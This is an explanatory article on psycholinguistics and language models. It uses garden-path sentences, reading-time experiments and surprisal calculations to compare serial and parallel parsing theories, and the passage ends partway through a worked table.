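# Using garden-path effects to test whether language models keep several parses or only the most likely one

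## Garden-path sentences and the question they are used to answer

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose opening words suggest one structure and whose later words fit only another. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", meaning to mislead them. Psycholinguists have used such sentences since the 1970s because the point where a reader stumbles is evidence of how the reader had interpreted the sentence so far. Researchers now test neural language models on the same sentences for much the same reason.

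Someone reading "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" one word at a time can interpret "fed" in two ways. It could be an ordinary past tense, in which case the girl is giving food to somebody, or a participle, as in "the girl who was fed", with "who was" left out. Most readers take it the first way, and "the lamb" seems to confirm this, since "The girl fed the lamb" could be a complete sentence. But "remained" doesn't fit, because the sentence already has a main verb and English requires "and" or some other link before a second one. The only structure that fits all the words is one in which somebody served the girl lamb and she remained calm about it. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a longer version that continues "despite having asked for beef", which makes this meaning easier to see.

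"The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm" means the same thing, but the extra words "who was" rule out the first structure before the reader reaches "fed", and "remained" is the main verb the reader expects.

A parse is one grammatical structure assigned to the words read so far. In the first sentence, the preferred parse has "fed" as the main verb, while the correct parse has it inside a clause describing the girl. "Remained" is the disambiguating word because it rules out the preferred parse. In *Sentence Processing*, Wagers and Dillon (2025) trace the misreading to the freedom to drop words like "who was" and to the fact that most English verbs have the same form for the past tense and the participle. "The girl given the lamb remained calm" is a little stiff, but readers don't mistake "given" for a past tense because the two forms of "give" differ.

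### The garden-path effect and the three standard ambiguities

Readers slow down at "remained". That alone shows little, since people read some words more slowly than others whatever comes before them. Researchers therefore subtract:

garden-path effect = reading time of "remained" in the ambiguous sentence − reading time of "remained" in the control sentence

The same word stands on both sides, so its length and its frequency in the language cancel out. What is left is, to a good approximation, the cost of the ambiguity. (Only an approximation: "remained" is the sixth word of one sentence and the eighth of the other.)

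Single reading times are very noisy, so a stable estimate takes many readers and many sentences. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) gathered the largest collection of reading times, from 2,000 people. They wrote 24 matched sets of sentences covering three ambiguities, and between 220 and 440 people read each item. The table shows one set, slightly shortened. The disambiguating word is "remained" in all three rows.

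| Ambiguity | Ambiguous sentence | Control sentence | Preferred parse | Correct parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm | "fed" is the main verb | "fed" belongs to a reduced relative clause describing the girl |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm | "the lamb" is the object of "found" | "the lamb" is the subject of an embedded clause |
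| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm | "the lamb" is the object of "attacked" | "attacked" has no object; "the lamb" is the subject of the next clause |

MV/RR stands for main verb or reduced relative, "reduced" because "who was" is missing. The most famous garden-path sentence, Thomas Bever's "The horse raced past the barn fell" from 1970, is of this type. In NP/S, the verb can take either a noun phrase (one finds a lamb) or a whole sentence (one finds that something is the case). In NP/Z, the verb can take either a noun phrase or no object (zero), and in writing a comma after the verb removes the ambiguity.

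Some competent writers leave the comma out. Huang and colleagues used a verb only if they found it at least once in the misleading form in a large corpus of American English, as in "Before the cousins moved it was a different story". They also had people rate the control sentences for plausibility and rewrote them until the average for each type passed 5 on a 7-point scale, so that slow reading would not merely reflect an implausible sentence. Because "remained" and the next two words are the same in all three members of a set, the three effects can also be compared with one another. Psycholinguists have long reported that the three ambiguities differ in how much difficulty they cause readers, and a good theory must also predict that ranking.

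### How researchers measure reading

In self-paced reading, a participant sees a row of dashes and presses a key to reveal the first word. Each further press reveals the next word and hides the previous one, and the time between presses counts as the reading time for the displayed word. The method runs in a web browser, which allowed Huang and colleagues to test so many people.

In eye-tracking studies, readers see the whole sentence at once while an infrared camera records where they look. Their eyes typically rest on a word for 200 to 300 milliseconds and then jump, usually forward but sometimes back to an earlier word. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*. Unlike key-press times, these recordings separate the time readers spent on a word before moving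 ahead from the time they spent going back and rereading.

The Maze task is less like ordinary reading. At each step, participants see two words and must choose the one that continues the sentence, while the experimenter measures how long they take. Finding a word that doesn't fit for every position took a lot of work until Boyce, Futrell and Levy (2020), in *Maze Made Easy*, automated it by using a language model to find words that are very improbable in the context.

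In the first two methods, part of the difficulty shows up late. A reader can press the key at "remained" after only recognising the word, then work out how it fits while looking at the next one. Boyce and colleagues note that the delay may not appear on the difficult word at all. Psycholinguists call this spillover, and it is why the test sentences continue past the disambiguating word. Huang and colleagues measured reading times on "remained" and the two words after it, and found the largest effects on the word immediately after "remained". Over all three words, readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer on the ambiguous MV/RR sentences than on their controls. The Maze task largely avoids spillover because participants can't choose a word confidently without first fitting it into the sentence. Forster, Guerrera and Elliott (2009), in *The Maze Task*, found garden-path effects that corresponded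 closely to those from eye tracking, without the spillover that sometimes occurs in eye tracking.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, tested NP/Z sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed" against two kinds of control. One had a comma after "adapt"; the other gave "adapt" a different object ("adapt their strategies"). In the Maze task, the garden-path effect was more than four times as large against the different-object control as against the comma control. In self-paced reading, the choice of control made hardly any difference. Their explanation is that in the Maze task the comma appears on both of the words participants choose between, so it doesn't help them choose and they can ignore it. The size of an effect in milliseconds therefore depends on the method and the control as well as the sentence, and numbers from different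 experiments shouldn't be compared without checking both.

### Language models and surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Older models based these probabilities on counts of how often short sequences of words occurred in a body of text. A neural language model is a network of adjustable numbers. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts these numbers so that the words that actually came next receive more probability. Most current models work with pieces of words, so a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

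Researchers usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context.

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with 1 bit of surprisal is expected half the time, and a word with 2 bits a quarter of the time (Boyce and Levy, 2023, *A-maze of Natural Stories*). Each further bit halves the probability.

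Suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/16 after "The girl who was fed the lamb", which is a surprisal of 4 bits. After "The girl fed the lamb", the same model gives it a probability of only 1/256, or 8 bits. The garden-path effect is the difference, 4 bits, calculated the same way as for reading times. These probabilities are invented, but Huang and colleagues found a similar difference of about 4 bits over the disambiguating region of MV/RR sentences with OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

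Garden-path effects in surprisal and in reading time can be compared because, in ordinary text, reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. Boyce and Levy found this for the Maze task, as others had for self-paced reading and eye tracking. Researchers can therefore use filler sentences, the ordinary sentences mixed into an experiment, to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, and then convert a model's garden-path effect into a predicted slowdown. The conversion correctly predicts that readers slow down on garden-path sentences, but with models like GPT-2 the predicted slowdown is far smaller than the one measured in self-paced reading.

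### One parse, a few, or all of them

When a reader has read "The girl fed the lamb" but not yet "remained", two parses still fit. The question is whether the reader holds only the main-verb parse, in which the girl did the feeding, or also the reduced-relative parse, in which someone fed the lamb to her.

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) sets out the possible answers. A serial parser keeps one parse and fits each new word into it. A fully parallel parser keeps every parse compatible with the words so far. A limited parallel parser keeps some of those parses and drops the rest. In the parallel parsers discussed here, each parse is weighted by its probability given the words so far.

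At "remained", a serial parser with the main-verb parse can't fit the new word into its structure and has to build or find another, which psycholinguists call reanalysis. A fully parallel parser already has the correct parse, at a low weight, and only needs to shift the weight onto it. A limited parser may be in either position, depending on whether it kept the correct parse. Wagers and Dillon report a continuing debate over whether the difficulty comes from reanalysis or from the low probability of the disambiguating word.

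For garden-path sentences, the number of parses a model keeps matters less than whether the correct one is among them just before the disambiguating word, and how much weight it has. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen point out that two parses of "The girl fed the lamb" may differ only in whether they leave room for a phrase after "the lamb" that describes it, such as "in the barn". Both treat "fed" as the main verb, so a parser could keep several parses like these and still have none that allows "remained" as the next word.

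Nobody can observe a human reader's parses directly, so researchers have to infer whether people keep several parses or one from reading times and from what readers say they understood. Hale's parser is easier to inspect because it works from a written grammar, and anyone can print its table of partial structures after each word. An ordinary neural language model has no such table. It takes in words and outputs probabilities, and its training never involves a parse. If the model has learned to distinguish the two uses of "fed", the distinction is somewhere in the numbers it computes in between, in a format nobody chose. Researchers therefore have no list of parses to count, and no setting that would limit the model to one parse so they could see what changes.

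Output probabilities also don't settle whether a model keeps several parses or only the most likely one, because a parallel model and a serial model can show the same garden-path effect. Suppose two models have just processed "The girl fed the lamb" and the next word is "remained". The parallel model keeps both parses. It gives the correct parse a weight of 1/16, and "remained" has a probability of 1/16 under that parse and 0 under the main-verb parse. The total probability is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256, which is a surprisal of 8 bits. The serial model keeps only the main-verb parse but, like neural models generally, gives every word some probability, even an ungrammatical one. If it gives "remained" a probability of 1/256, the surprisal is also 8 bits. In the control sentence, both models have only the correct parse to work with and give "remained" a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. The garden-path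 effect is therefore 8 − 4 = 4 bits for both models.

Levy (2007) points out in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* that, if surprisal explains reading difficulty, any two processes that give the same word probabilities predict the same difficulty, whatever structures they build internally. Levy finds this convenient because it allows a theory of reading times to stay neutral about the details of grammar, but it also makes it harder to infer from surprisal which parses a model holds.

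A standard language model also has no reading time to measure, because it doesn't spend longer on a hard word than on an easy one. But researchers can have a model continue "The girl fed the lamb" a thousand times from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person, and they can record or alter its internal numbers partway through a sentence. Instead of using an ordinary model, they can also train a network that predicts words and grammatical structure together, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen did. The parses in such a network are explicit, and the experimenter decides how many it can keep after each word.

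## The view that readers keep one parse and repair it

The best-known serial account of reading is the garden-path theory, which Lyn Frazier, Janet Dean Fodor and Keith Rayner developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. On this account, someone who has read "The girl fed the lamb" has built only the main-verb parse and doesn't notice that another parse was possible until a later word doesn't fit it.

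Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, argued that readers routinely misparse ordinary sentences and usually correct the mistake without noticing it. Bever's sentence about the horse is unusual only because the correction fails.

One argument for keeping a single parse is that the alternatives multiply quickly. Lewis (2000), in *Falsifying Serial and Parallel Parsing Models*, gives the example "Mary suspected the students who saw her". Mary may suspect the students, or suspect that they did something. "Her" may be the person they saw or the owner of something they saw, as in "her dogs". The students may have seen a person or thing, or an event, as in "saw her jogging". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 structures after seven words. Lewis lists a continuation for each, from "yesterday" to "dogs fighting yesterday were cheating on the exam", and none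 of them feels like a garden path. A parallel parser would have to carry all eight structures, whereas a serial parser carries one and makes a small repair when necessary.

Lewis relied on intuition, since nobody had yet run an experiment on such sentences. The argument is also stronger against a parser that stores eight complete structures than against one like Hale's, which uses a table to store the structures' shared parts only once.

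### Two rules for choosing the first parse

If readers build only one parse, the theory has to specify which one. In *The sausage machine*, Frazier and Fodor (1978) proposed a parser with two stages. The first groups a few words at a time into phrases, and the second joins the phrases into a sentence. On this account, the first stage's limited capacity explains some of readers' preferences. Frazier later argued that two rules account for many of the preferences other researchers had described individually.

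Minimal attachment: add each new word using the fewest nodes the grammar allows. (A node is a unit in the tree diagram of a sentence, such as a noun phrase or a clause.)

Late closure: where the grammar allows it, put each new word into the phrase or clause already under construction.

Minimal attachment explains why readers misread the NP/S sentence "The girl found the lamb remained calm". At "the lamb", the reader could attach the noun phrase directly to the verb phrase that begins with "found", or first add a node for an embedded clause and make "the lamb" its subject. The first option takes fewer nodes, so the reader assumes that the girl found a lamb. By the same rule, the reader takes "fed" as a main verb in the MV/RR sentence, because a relative clause inside the subject would need extra nodes.

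Late closure explains why readers first misread the NP/Z sentence "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm". When they reach "the lamb", they are still reading the clause that began with "When", and "attacked" can still take an object. They therefore read "the lamb" as that object instead of ending the clause and making "the lamb" the subject of the next one.

Neither rule refers to what the words mean or how often a given verb takes an object. Proponents of the theory thought readers chose the first parse on grammatical grounds alone. Wagers and Dillon recount that this claim drove much of the field's research in the 1980s. On this theory, readers prefer simple structures because they can build them sooner, and so have something to interpret after every word.

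### What readers' eyes did

Frazier and Rayner tested the rules on 16 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student bit on a bar to keep their head still while a tracker recorded the position of their right eye every millisecond. The students read 32 test sentences mixed with 72 others and answered a question after about every tenth sentence.

Half the test sentences tested late closure. One version of each fitted the parse that the rule selects. For example, in a sentence beginning "Since Jay always jogs a mile and a half this seems", "a mile and a half" is what Jay jogs. Another version left out "this", which contradicted that parse because "a mile and a half" then had to be the subject of "seems". The other half tested minimal attachment in the same way, with sentences such as "His second wife will claim the inheritance belongs to her". None of the sentences contained a comma.

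Frazier and Rayner compared the theory with two rivals. If readers built both parses, they should slow down at the ambiguous phrase in every version, because building two parses takes more work than building one. If they put off the decision, they should slow down at the disambiguating words in every version, because that is where they would make it. Only readers who had already committed to one parse should have trouble at the disambiguating words in one version but not the other.

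The table gives reading times for the late-closure sentences with a long ambiguous phrase, in milliseconds per letter. It includes rereading.

| Version | Before the ambiguous phrase | Ambiguous phrase | Next two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the preferred parse ("a mile and a half seems") | 65 | 72 | 102 |
| Fits the preferred parse ("a mile and a half this seems") | 55 | 50 | 63 |

Readers slowed down almost as soon as they reached the disambiguating words. In the contradicting version, their last look before those words averaged 236 milliseconds, and their first look at them averaged 301. In the fitting version, the average rose only from 243 to 260. The minimal-attachment sentences gave a similar result. On the first pass, readers spent about the same time on the ambiguous phrase whichever way the sentence turned out, and no longer than on the words before it.

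Half the late-closure items were odd run-on sentences such as "John was hitting Jack was pitching and Gerry was coaching Tom", which any reader would find hard. Without them, the effect was smaller but still present. A bigger weakness is that Frazier and Rayner compared the ambiguous phrase with earlier words in the same sentence. They acknowledged that a comparison with unambiguous words in the same position would have made a stronger test. They also acknowledged that they had tested only the simplest kind of parallel parser. A parallel parser that drops one parse less easily than the other could produce the same asymmetry, although that would not explain why the ambiguous phrase was no harder to read.

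Frazier and Rayner also used readers' backward eye movements, or regressions, to work out how people recover. They assumed that the eyes go to the words the parser is working on. A reader who starts the whole sentence again should jump to the first word, and one who undoes each decision in turn should move back step by step. A reader who can tell what went wrong should go straight to the ambiguous phrase. The last pattern was the most common. When readers returned to the beginning, they had almost always reached the end of the sentence first, and there was no sign of anyone working backwards step by step. Some readers didn't look back at all but paused longer on the disambiguating words, so recovery doesn't always require rereading.

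Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers diagnose the error and revise only the part that caused it. Their counts of regressions (backward eye movements) support this less clearly than the reading times support the two rules. In late-closure sentences that contradicted the preferred parse, 38% of regressions went from the disambiguating words to the ambiguous phrase, compared with 30% in the versions that fitted the parse, where there was nothing to revise. The number of regressions is better evidence, since 70% of the regressions in late-closure sentences came from the contradicting versions.

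Diagnosis would also explain why some garden paths are much harder than others. In "The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy", "would not" lacks a subject, and the noun phrase just before it can serve as one. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", "fell" also lacks a subject, but no noun phrase is available. The reader looks for a place to attach "fell", but the mistake occurred four words earlier, at "raced".

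### Starting again or repairing the parse

At "remained" in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", a serial reader has several things to do. Van Dyke and Lewis (2003), in *Distinguishing effects of structure and decay on attachment and repair*, divide the job into four steps:

1. Find the wrong link, which is the one between "attacked" and "the lamb".
2. Undo it.
3. Switch "attacked" to its use without an object.
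4. Attach "remained", with "the lamb" as its subject.

Only the first three are extra work, because readers have to attach each new word in any sentence. (The second step may be incomplete: Christianson and colleagues (2001) found that readers often go on believing part of the misreading.)

Researchers disagree about how much of the first parse readers keep when they revise it. In a repair, the reader keeps the existing structure and changes only the faulty links. *Recent developments in the NL-Soar garden path theory* (Lewis, 1992) describes a computer model of this kind, which follows one parse at a time and has a limited ability to repair it. The main argument for repair, which Lewis set out more fully in 1998, is that it saves work because the reader doesn't have to rebuild the parts that were right.

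Grodner, Gibson and colleagues (2003), in *Against Repair-Based Reanalysis in Sentence Comprehension*, think readers start again, at least from the point where the ambiguity began, rather than repair the first parse. Besides attaching each new word, as in ordinary reading, a reader who repairs a parse must decide which attachment to undo and where to put the detached words. Grodner and colleagues see no evidence that building structure is hard enough to justify these extra steps, given that people do it for every sentence they read. In some sentences, the first parse also leaves almost nothing to reuse. For example, a reader who takes "fires" as a noun in "The warehouse fires many employees each spring" (as it is in "The warehouse fires cause a lot of damage") can keep little except the spelling. Readers must therefore be able to start again in some cases, and Grodner and colleagues ask why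 they would need a second method.

A reader who starts again could return to a marker left at an earlier choice rather than to the first word. Keeping these markers takes much less memory than keeping a second parse. Van Dyke and Lewis propose a model between restarting and repair, in which the disambiguating word cues the reader to retrieve from memory the other use of the verb and the noun phrase it needs. The reader retrieves the noun phrase whole, as in a repair, but in the same way as in any other sentence.

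The best way to look for an effect of repair is to compare NP/S and NP/Z sentences. Patrick Sturt, Martin Pickering and Matthew Crocker did this in 1999, using verbs matched for how often they take an object. Van Dyke and Lewis report that the garden-path effect in that study was about 400 milliseconds for NP/Z sentences and 87 for NP/S. The repairs that the two structures require may explain the difference. To correct "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the reader inserts a clause between "found" and "the lamb", but "the lamb" stays inside the verb phrase that "found" began. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", the reader has to move "the lamb" out of the verb phrase that "attacked" began.

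Grodner and colleagues suspected that the difference arose before the repair, because readers might favour the wrong parse more strongly in NP/Z sentences. People seem to give a sentence an intonation even when they read silently, and to prefer dividing it into parts of similar weight. The correct parse of "Because the employees negotiated the contract would be changed" needs a break after only four words. If the sentence begins "Because the employees who initiated the strike negotiated", the first part is heavy enough to stand alone, but the repair is the same.

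They tested this on 53 students, using self-paced reading. Without the added clause, the garden-path effect was 64 milliseconds per word for NP/Z sentences and 17 for NP/S. With the clause, the effects were 34 and 26, too close to tell apart. If NP/Z sentences were hard because of the repair they require, the extra words shouldn't have helped. But the evidence that they helped is borderline (p = 0.055 across participants and 0.096 across sentences), so NP/Z sentences may still be harder to repair.

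### A first parse that varies from trial to trial

Minimal attachment predicts the same first parse for every verb, but readers' difficulty depends on the verb. "The gourmet picked by the judges did not deserve to win" is harder to read than the same sentence with "selected". John Trueswell showed in 1996 that this difference depends on how often each verb occurs as a participle, and "selected" does so more often than "picked". A theory with fixed rules can still account for this, because readers might misparse both sentences and recover faster from the one with "selected".

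A finding by Neal Pearlmutter and Aaron Mendelsohn is harder to explain with fixed rules. Their readers had more trouble with "bombed" in "The report that the dictator bombed the country seemed to be false" than with "described" in the same place. A report is something a dictator could plausibly describe but not bomb. Some readers must therefore have been considering a parse in which the dictator did something to the report, although fixed rules would have kept them from building it. Lewis accepted that a serial parser that always makes the same choice couldn't explain this.

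Van Gompel, Pickering and Traxler (2001), in *Reanalysis in sentence processing*, defend a serial theory called the unrestricted race model. When a word could attach in more than one way, the reader starts building all the options at once and adopts whichever is finished first. The race is "unrestricted" because any kind of information can speed up an option, including the verb's usual pattern, the meaning of the words and the earlier context. Chance also affects the speeds, so the same person could parse the same sentence differently on two occasions. The reader takes only the winning option on to the next word, and has to reanalyse if it fails.

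The average garden-path effect is then the product of two numbers:

average effect = share of trials on which the wrong parse wins × cost of reanalysis

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reanalysis takes 500 milliseconds. If the main-verb parse wins on 80% of trials with "picked" and 50% of trials with "selected", the average effects are 400 and 250 milliseconds. These averages follow the frequency of the participle closely, as they would if readers kept both parses and weighted them by probability. Yet on every trial the reader had only one parse, and took either an extra 500 milliseconds or no extra time. The difficulty at "bombed" likewise comes from the trials on which the less common parse won.

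According to Wagers and Dillon, current theories of reanalysis generally assume that choices vary by chance in this way. This assumption makes serial parsing much harder to refute, because an effect that varies smoothly with frequency no longer counts against it.

### What would count against serial parsing

Serial theories still make falsifiable predictions. If readers keep only one parse, they have no alternatives to maintain, so an ambiguous stretch shouldn't take longer to read than an unambiguous one with the same structure, and it may even take less time. Removing "that" from "Mary suspected that the students who saw her" raises the number of possible structures from four to eight, but one of the new structures, in which Mary suspects the students, is simpler than any of the original four. A reader who follows minimal attachment will choose it and should read faster. Lewis knew of no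 parallel model that predicted this. The race model also allows ambiguity to help, and van Gompel and colleagues report that readers had less difficulty when both parses remained possible than when the meaning ruled one out.

Another prediction is that reanalysis adds difficulty of its own, which depends on how clearly the disambiguating words show what went wrong. In an example Lewis takes from Janet Dean Fodor and Atsu Inoue, "Have the soldiers marched to the barracks tomorrow" looks like a question until the last word, and many people never see that it is an order. "Have the soldiers marched to the barracks, would you" is much easier. The two sentences are identical up to "barracks", so a parser that ranks its parses word by word gives the order the same rank in both, and that parse should be available in both or neither. A serial reader can do better with "would you" because it is a clearer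 sign of the mistake. Lewis concedes that a parallel parser could do the same if it could also reanalyse, so this is evidence for reanalysis more than for keeping a single parse.

The race model also predicts how the slowdown varies across trials. With the invented numbers for "picked", a reader should slow down by about 500 milliseconds on four trials in five and not at all on the rest. A reader who always keeps both parses, with the same weights each time, should slow down by about 400 milliseconds on every trial. The average slowdown is the same for both readers, so an experimenter has to look at the spread of reading times to tell them apart.

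## The view that readers keep several parses ranked by probability

When people hear an ambiguous word, they briefly keep several of its meanings active. David Swinney found in 1979 that hearing "bugs" made words related to both insects and spying easier to recognise, even in a sentence plainly about insects. The effect on words related to spying disappeared within about a second. Later work found that a word's more common meanings become more active than its rarer ones, and that context can make a rare meaning more active.

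Serial theories imply that readers process grammar differently from words, although grammatical ambiguity often begins with a single word too. "Fed" can be a past tense or a past participle, and a reader who activates both forms has the start of both parses of "The girl fed the lamb". In *A Probabilistic Model of Lexical and Syntactic Access and Disambiguation*, Jurafsky (1995) objected to having one kind of process for words and another for sentences, and proposed a single parallel process for both.

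Jurafsky also pointed to ambiguities that readers seem able to leave open. "The warehouse fires destroyed all the buildings" and "The warehouse fires a dozen employees each year" begin with the same three words, and Frazier and Rayner found in 1987 that neither causes a garden-path effect. A parser that commits to one parse at "fires" should fail on one of them. A serial theory can add a rule for delaying the choice, but Jurafsky saw no independent reason for such a rule, and a parser that keeps both parses doesn't need it.

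Supporters of parallel parsing agree that readers rank several parses, but disagree about how many parses readers keep and why the disambiguating word takes longer to read.

### Parses that compete for activation

MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg (1994) argued in *The Lexical Nature of Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* that lexical and syntactic ambiguity both arise from the way people store words, and that one mechanism resolves both. John Trueswell and Michael Tanenhaus proposed a similar theory in the same year. As Novick, Kim and Trueswell describe these theories, recognising a word activates its grammatical options, and the more frequent options are activated more strongly. Choosing between parses is then largely a matter of choosing between the options of one word.

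Other information also affects the ranking. Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman observed in 1985 that "The teachers taught by the Berlitz method passed the test" is a garden path, but that the sentence is much easier with "children" in place of "teachers". Children are more likely to be taught than to teach, which favours the reduced-relative parse. Wagers and Dillon describe this as ranking parses by how well each satisfies many constraints at once, with no early stage that uses only grammar.

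Competition models built on this idea give each parse an activation and adjust the activations in repeated cycles until one parse passes a threshold. The number of cycles is the predicted reading time for the word. In a very simple version, each cycle multiplies a parse's activation *a* by 1 + *a* and then rescales all the activations to add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a parse that starts at 0.8 against a rival at 0.2 wins in two cycles, while one that starts at 0.55 against 0.45 takes nine. At "remained", the evidence turns against the parse that was ahead, and the predicted reading time depends on how many cycles the other parse takes to overtake it and reach the threshold.

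Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus built a fuller model for main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) sentences in 1995. It combined the preceding discourse, how often the verb occurs as a participle, and whether the reader could already glimpse "by" after the verb. Jurafsky reports that how long the two parses competed in the model predicted how long readers first looked at the verb.

The nine cycles in the example point to a problem with competition models. Competition is slowest when two parses are evenly matched, so these models predict slow reading at a balanced ambiguity even if neither parse has failed. Van Gompel and colleagues found that readers had less difficulty where both parses remained possible. Levy separates two claims that competition models combine: that readers weigh many sources of information to rank several parses, and that reading time is the time the parses spend competing. The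 finding counts against only the second claim.

### Dropping the improbable parses

The number of parses can grow quickly as prepositional phrases are added. A verb with an object and one prepositional phrase, as in "saw the man on the hill", has two structures, since the phrase can describe the man or the seeing. Two such phrases give 5 structures, three give 14 and four give 42. Storing the shared parts in a table keeps the grammatical structures manageable, which answers Lewis's argument about "Mary suspected the students who saw her". Jurafsky doubted that this works for meaning. Two parses can share a noun phrase in the table because its internal structure doesn't matter to the rest of the tree, but they may need to interpret that noun phrase differently. Jurafsky therefore proposed that readers drop unlikely parses as they read.

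Edward Gibson had built a parser of this kind in 1991. It ranked parses by the load they place on memory, and dropped any parse with a much heavier load than the best one. Each noun phrase without a role in the sentence added load, as did each role without a noun phrase. Jurafsky replaced load with probability. A parse's probability is the product of the probabilities of the grammar rules it uses and of the patterns its verbs appear in (with or without an object, for example). His parser drops a parse when its probability falls below about a fifth of the best parse's, so it may keep one parse after some words and several after others.

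In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the parser drops the correct parse at "raced". The main-verb parse uses "race" without an object, which has a probability of 0.92. In the correct parse, a reduced relative, somebody raced the horse, so "race" takes an object, which has a probability of 0.08. This parse also needs an extra rule for attaching a clause to a noun phrase, with a probability of 0.14.

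main verb : reduced relative = 0.92 : (0.08 × 0.14) ≈ 82 : 1

Four words later, "fell" fits none of the remaining parses. The reader then has to reanalyse, as a serial reader who chose the wrong parse would.

The table gives Jurafsky's ratios for four sentences. In the second, "complex" is a noun and "houses" is the verb.

| Sentence | Preferred parse : rival | Rival dropped? | Garden path? |
|---|---|---|---|
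| The horse raced past the barn fell | 82:1 | Yes | Yes |
| The complex houses married and single students and their families | 267:1 | Yes | Yes |
| The warehouse fires a dozen employees each year | 3.8:1 | No | No |
| The bird found in the room died | 3.7:1 | No | No |

Jurafsky used examples like these to place the cut-off between 3.8:1 and 5.6:1. The lower bound is the ratio for "The warehouse fires", which readers can understand either way. The upper bound is the ratio for "which church the reporter asked anxiously about", where Tanenhaus and colleagues had found a milder difficulty. Readers stumbled at "asked", as though they had kept only the parse in which the reporter puts a question to a church.

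"The bird found in the room died" has the same structure as the sentence about the horse but is easier to read, which a theory based only on structure can't explain. But Jurafsky's calculation for the bird sentence includes two rule probabilities, 0.48 for the main-verb parse and 0.92 for the reduced relative, that the calculation for the horse sentence leaves out. Adding them to the horse calculation lowers its ratio from 82:1 to 43:1, and the parser would still drop the correct parse. Removing them from the bird calculation raises its ratio from 3.7:1 to about 7:1, and the parser would then drop the correct parse of a sentence that readers find easy.

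The ranking has better support than the exact cut-off. In 1982, Marilyn Ford and colleagues asked people what "on the beach" describes in two sentences. For "The women kept the dogs on the beach", 95% said it described where the women kept the dogs. For "The women discussed the dogs on the beach", 90% said it described which dogs they discussed. A rule that counts nodes has to choose the same parse for both verbs. Jurafsky's probabilities favour the more popular answer for each verb, by 12 to 1 for "kept" but only 53% to 47% for "discussed".

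Probability also explains why minimal attachment works as often as it does. Every extra rule multiplies a parse's probability by a number below 1, so a parse with more nodes is usually less probable. But a parse with an extra rule can still be more probable than a simpler one if it uses a more common pattern for the verb.

As Jurafsky acknowledged, this parser makes difficulty all or nothing. It either has the correct parse or it doesn't, so it can't explain why some garden paths are harder than others.

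### Keeping every parse

A fully parallel parser never drops a parse that still fits the words, so it needs some other reason for readers to slow down at "remained". Hale's paper, which won the Association for Computational Linguistics' Test of Time Award in 2026, found one in the probability of the word itself. In a parser that keeps every parse, that probability is an average over the parses:

P(next word | words so far) = Σ P(parse | words so far) × P(next word | parse, words so far)

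The sum runs over all parses of the words so far. Each parse gives the next word some probability, and the parse's own probability is its weight in the average. For the parallel model in the earlier invented example, with the main-verb parse first, the average is

P("remained") = (15/16 × 0) + (1/16 × 1/16) = 1/256, or 8 bits

The control sentence came to 4 bits, and the only difference is that the correct parse has a weight of 1 there. So if no other parse allows the disambiguating word,

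garden-path effect in bits = −log₂(weight of the correct parse just before that word)

If the correct parse has a weight of 1/16, the effect is 4 bits, and if it has a weight of 1/1,000, the effect is about 10 bits. The effect is smaller if the wrong parse also gives the word some probability. Difficulty is therefore graded, which it wasn't in Jurafsky's parser. For example, a verb that occurs more often as a participle gives the reduced-relative parse more weight, which makes the effect smaller.

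Hale calculated surprisal without listing the parses one by one. The method starts from a grammar whose rule probabilities Hale estimated from 500 sentences of newspaper text. After each word, the parser adds up the probabilities of all the structures that begin with the words so far. Each new word can only rule structures out, so this total never rises.

surprisal = log₂(total before the word ÷ total after the word)

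With a small grammar for "The horse raced past the barn fell", no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit. At "fell", the total probability of the parses that fit the words so far drops by a factor of about 60, which is a surprisal of 5.9 bits. Hale interpreted this drop as the work a reader does to reject every structure that the word contradicts. The more probable those structures were together, the more work it takes.

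Hale also compared "The banker told about the buy-back resigned" with "The banker who was told about the buy-back resigned". "Resigned" had a surprisal of 6.7 bits in the first and 5.9 in the second, a garden-path effect of 0.8 bits. The effect was in the right direction, but Hale didn't try to match its size to reading times. With a much larger grammar and vocabulary, the surprisal of "resigned" in the first sentence rose to 12.9 bits, but the ordinary nouns "banker" and "buy-back" had 11.9, so high surprisal alone doesn't identify a garden path.

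### Surprisal as a change in belief

Levy reached the same formula from a different starting point. Suppose that after each word a reader has a probability for every complete structure the sentence could turn out to have, including the words still to come. A new word changes these probabilities, and Levy's one assumption is that the difficulty of the word is the size of the change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of measuring how far one probability distribution is from another:

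divergence = Σ after(T) × log₂(after(T) ÷ before(T))

T stands for a complete structure, and "before" and "after" are its probabilities before and after the new word. If the word doesn't change any probabilities, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0.

The table applies this to "The girl fed the lamb", with the same invented probabilities as above. To keep the table short, we assume that only two sentences continue with "remained".

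| Complete structures that begin "The girl fed the lamb" | Before "remained" | After "remained" |
|---|---|---|
| All those with "fed" as the main verb | 960/1,024 | 0 |
| All those with a reduced relative clause and some other next word | 60/1,024 | 0 |
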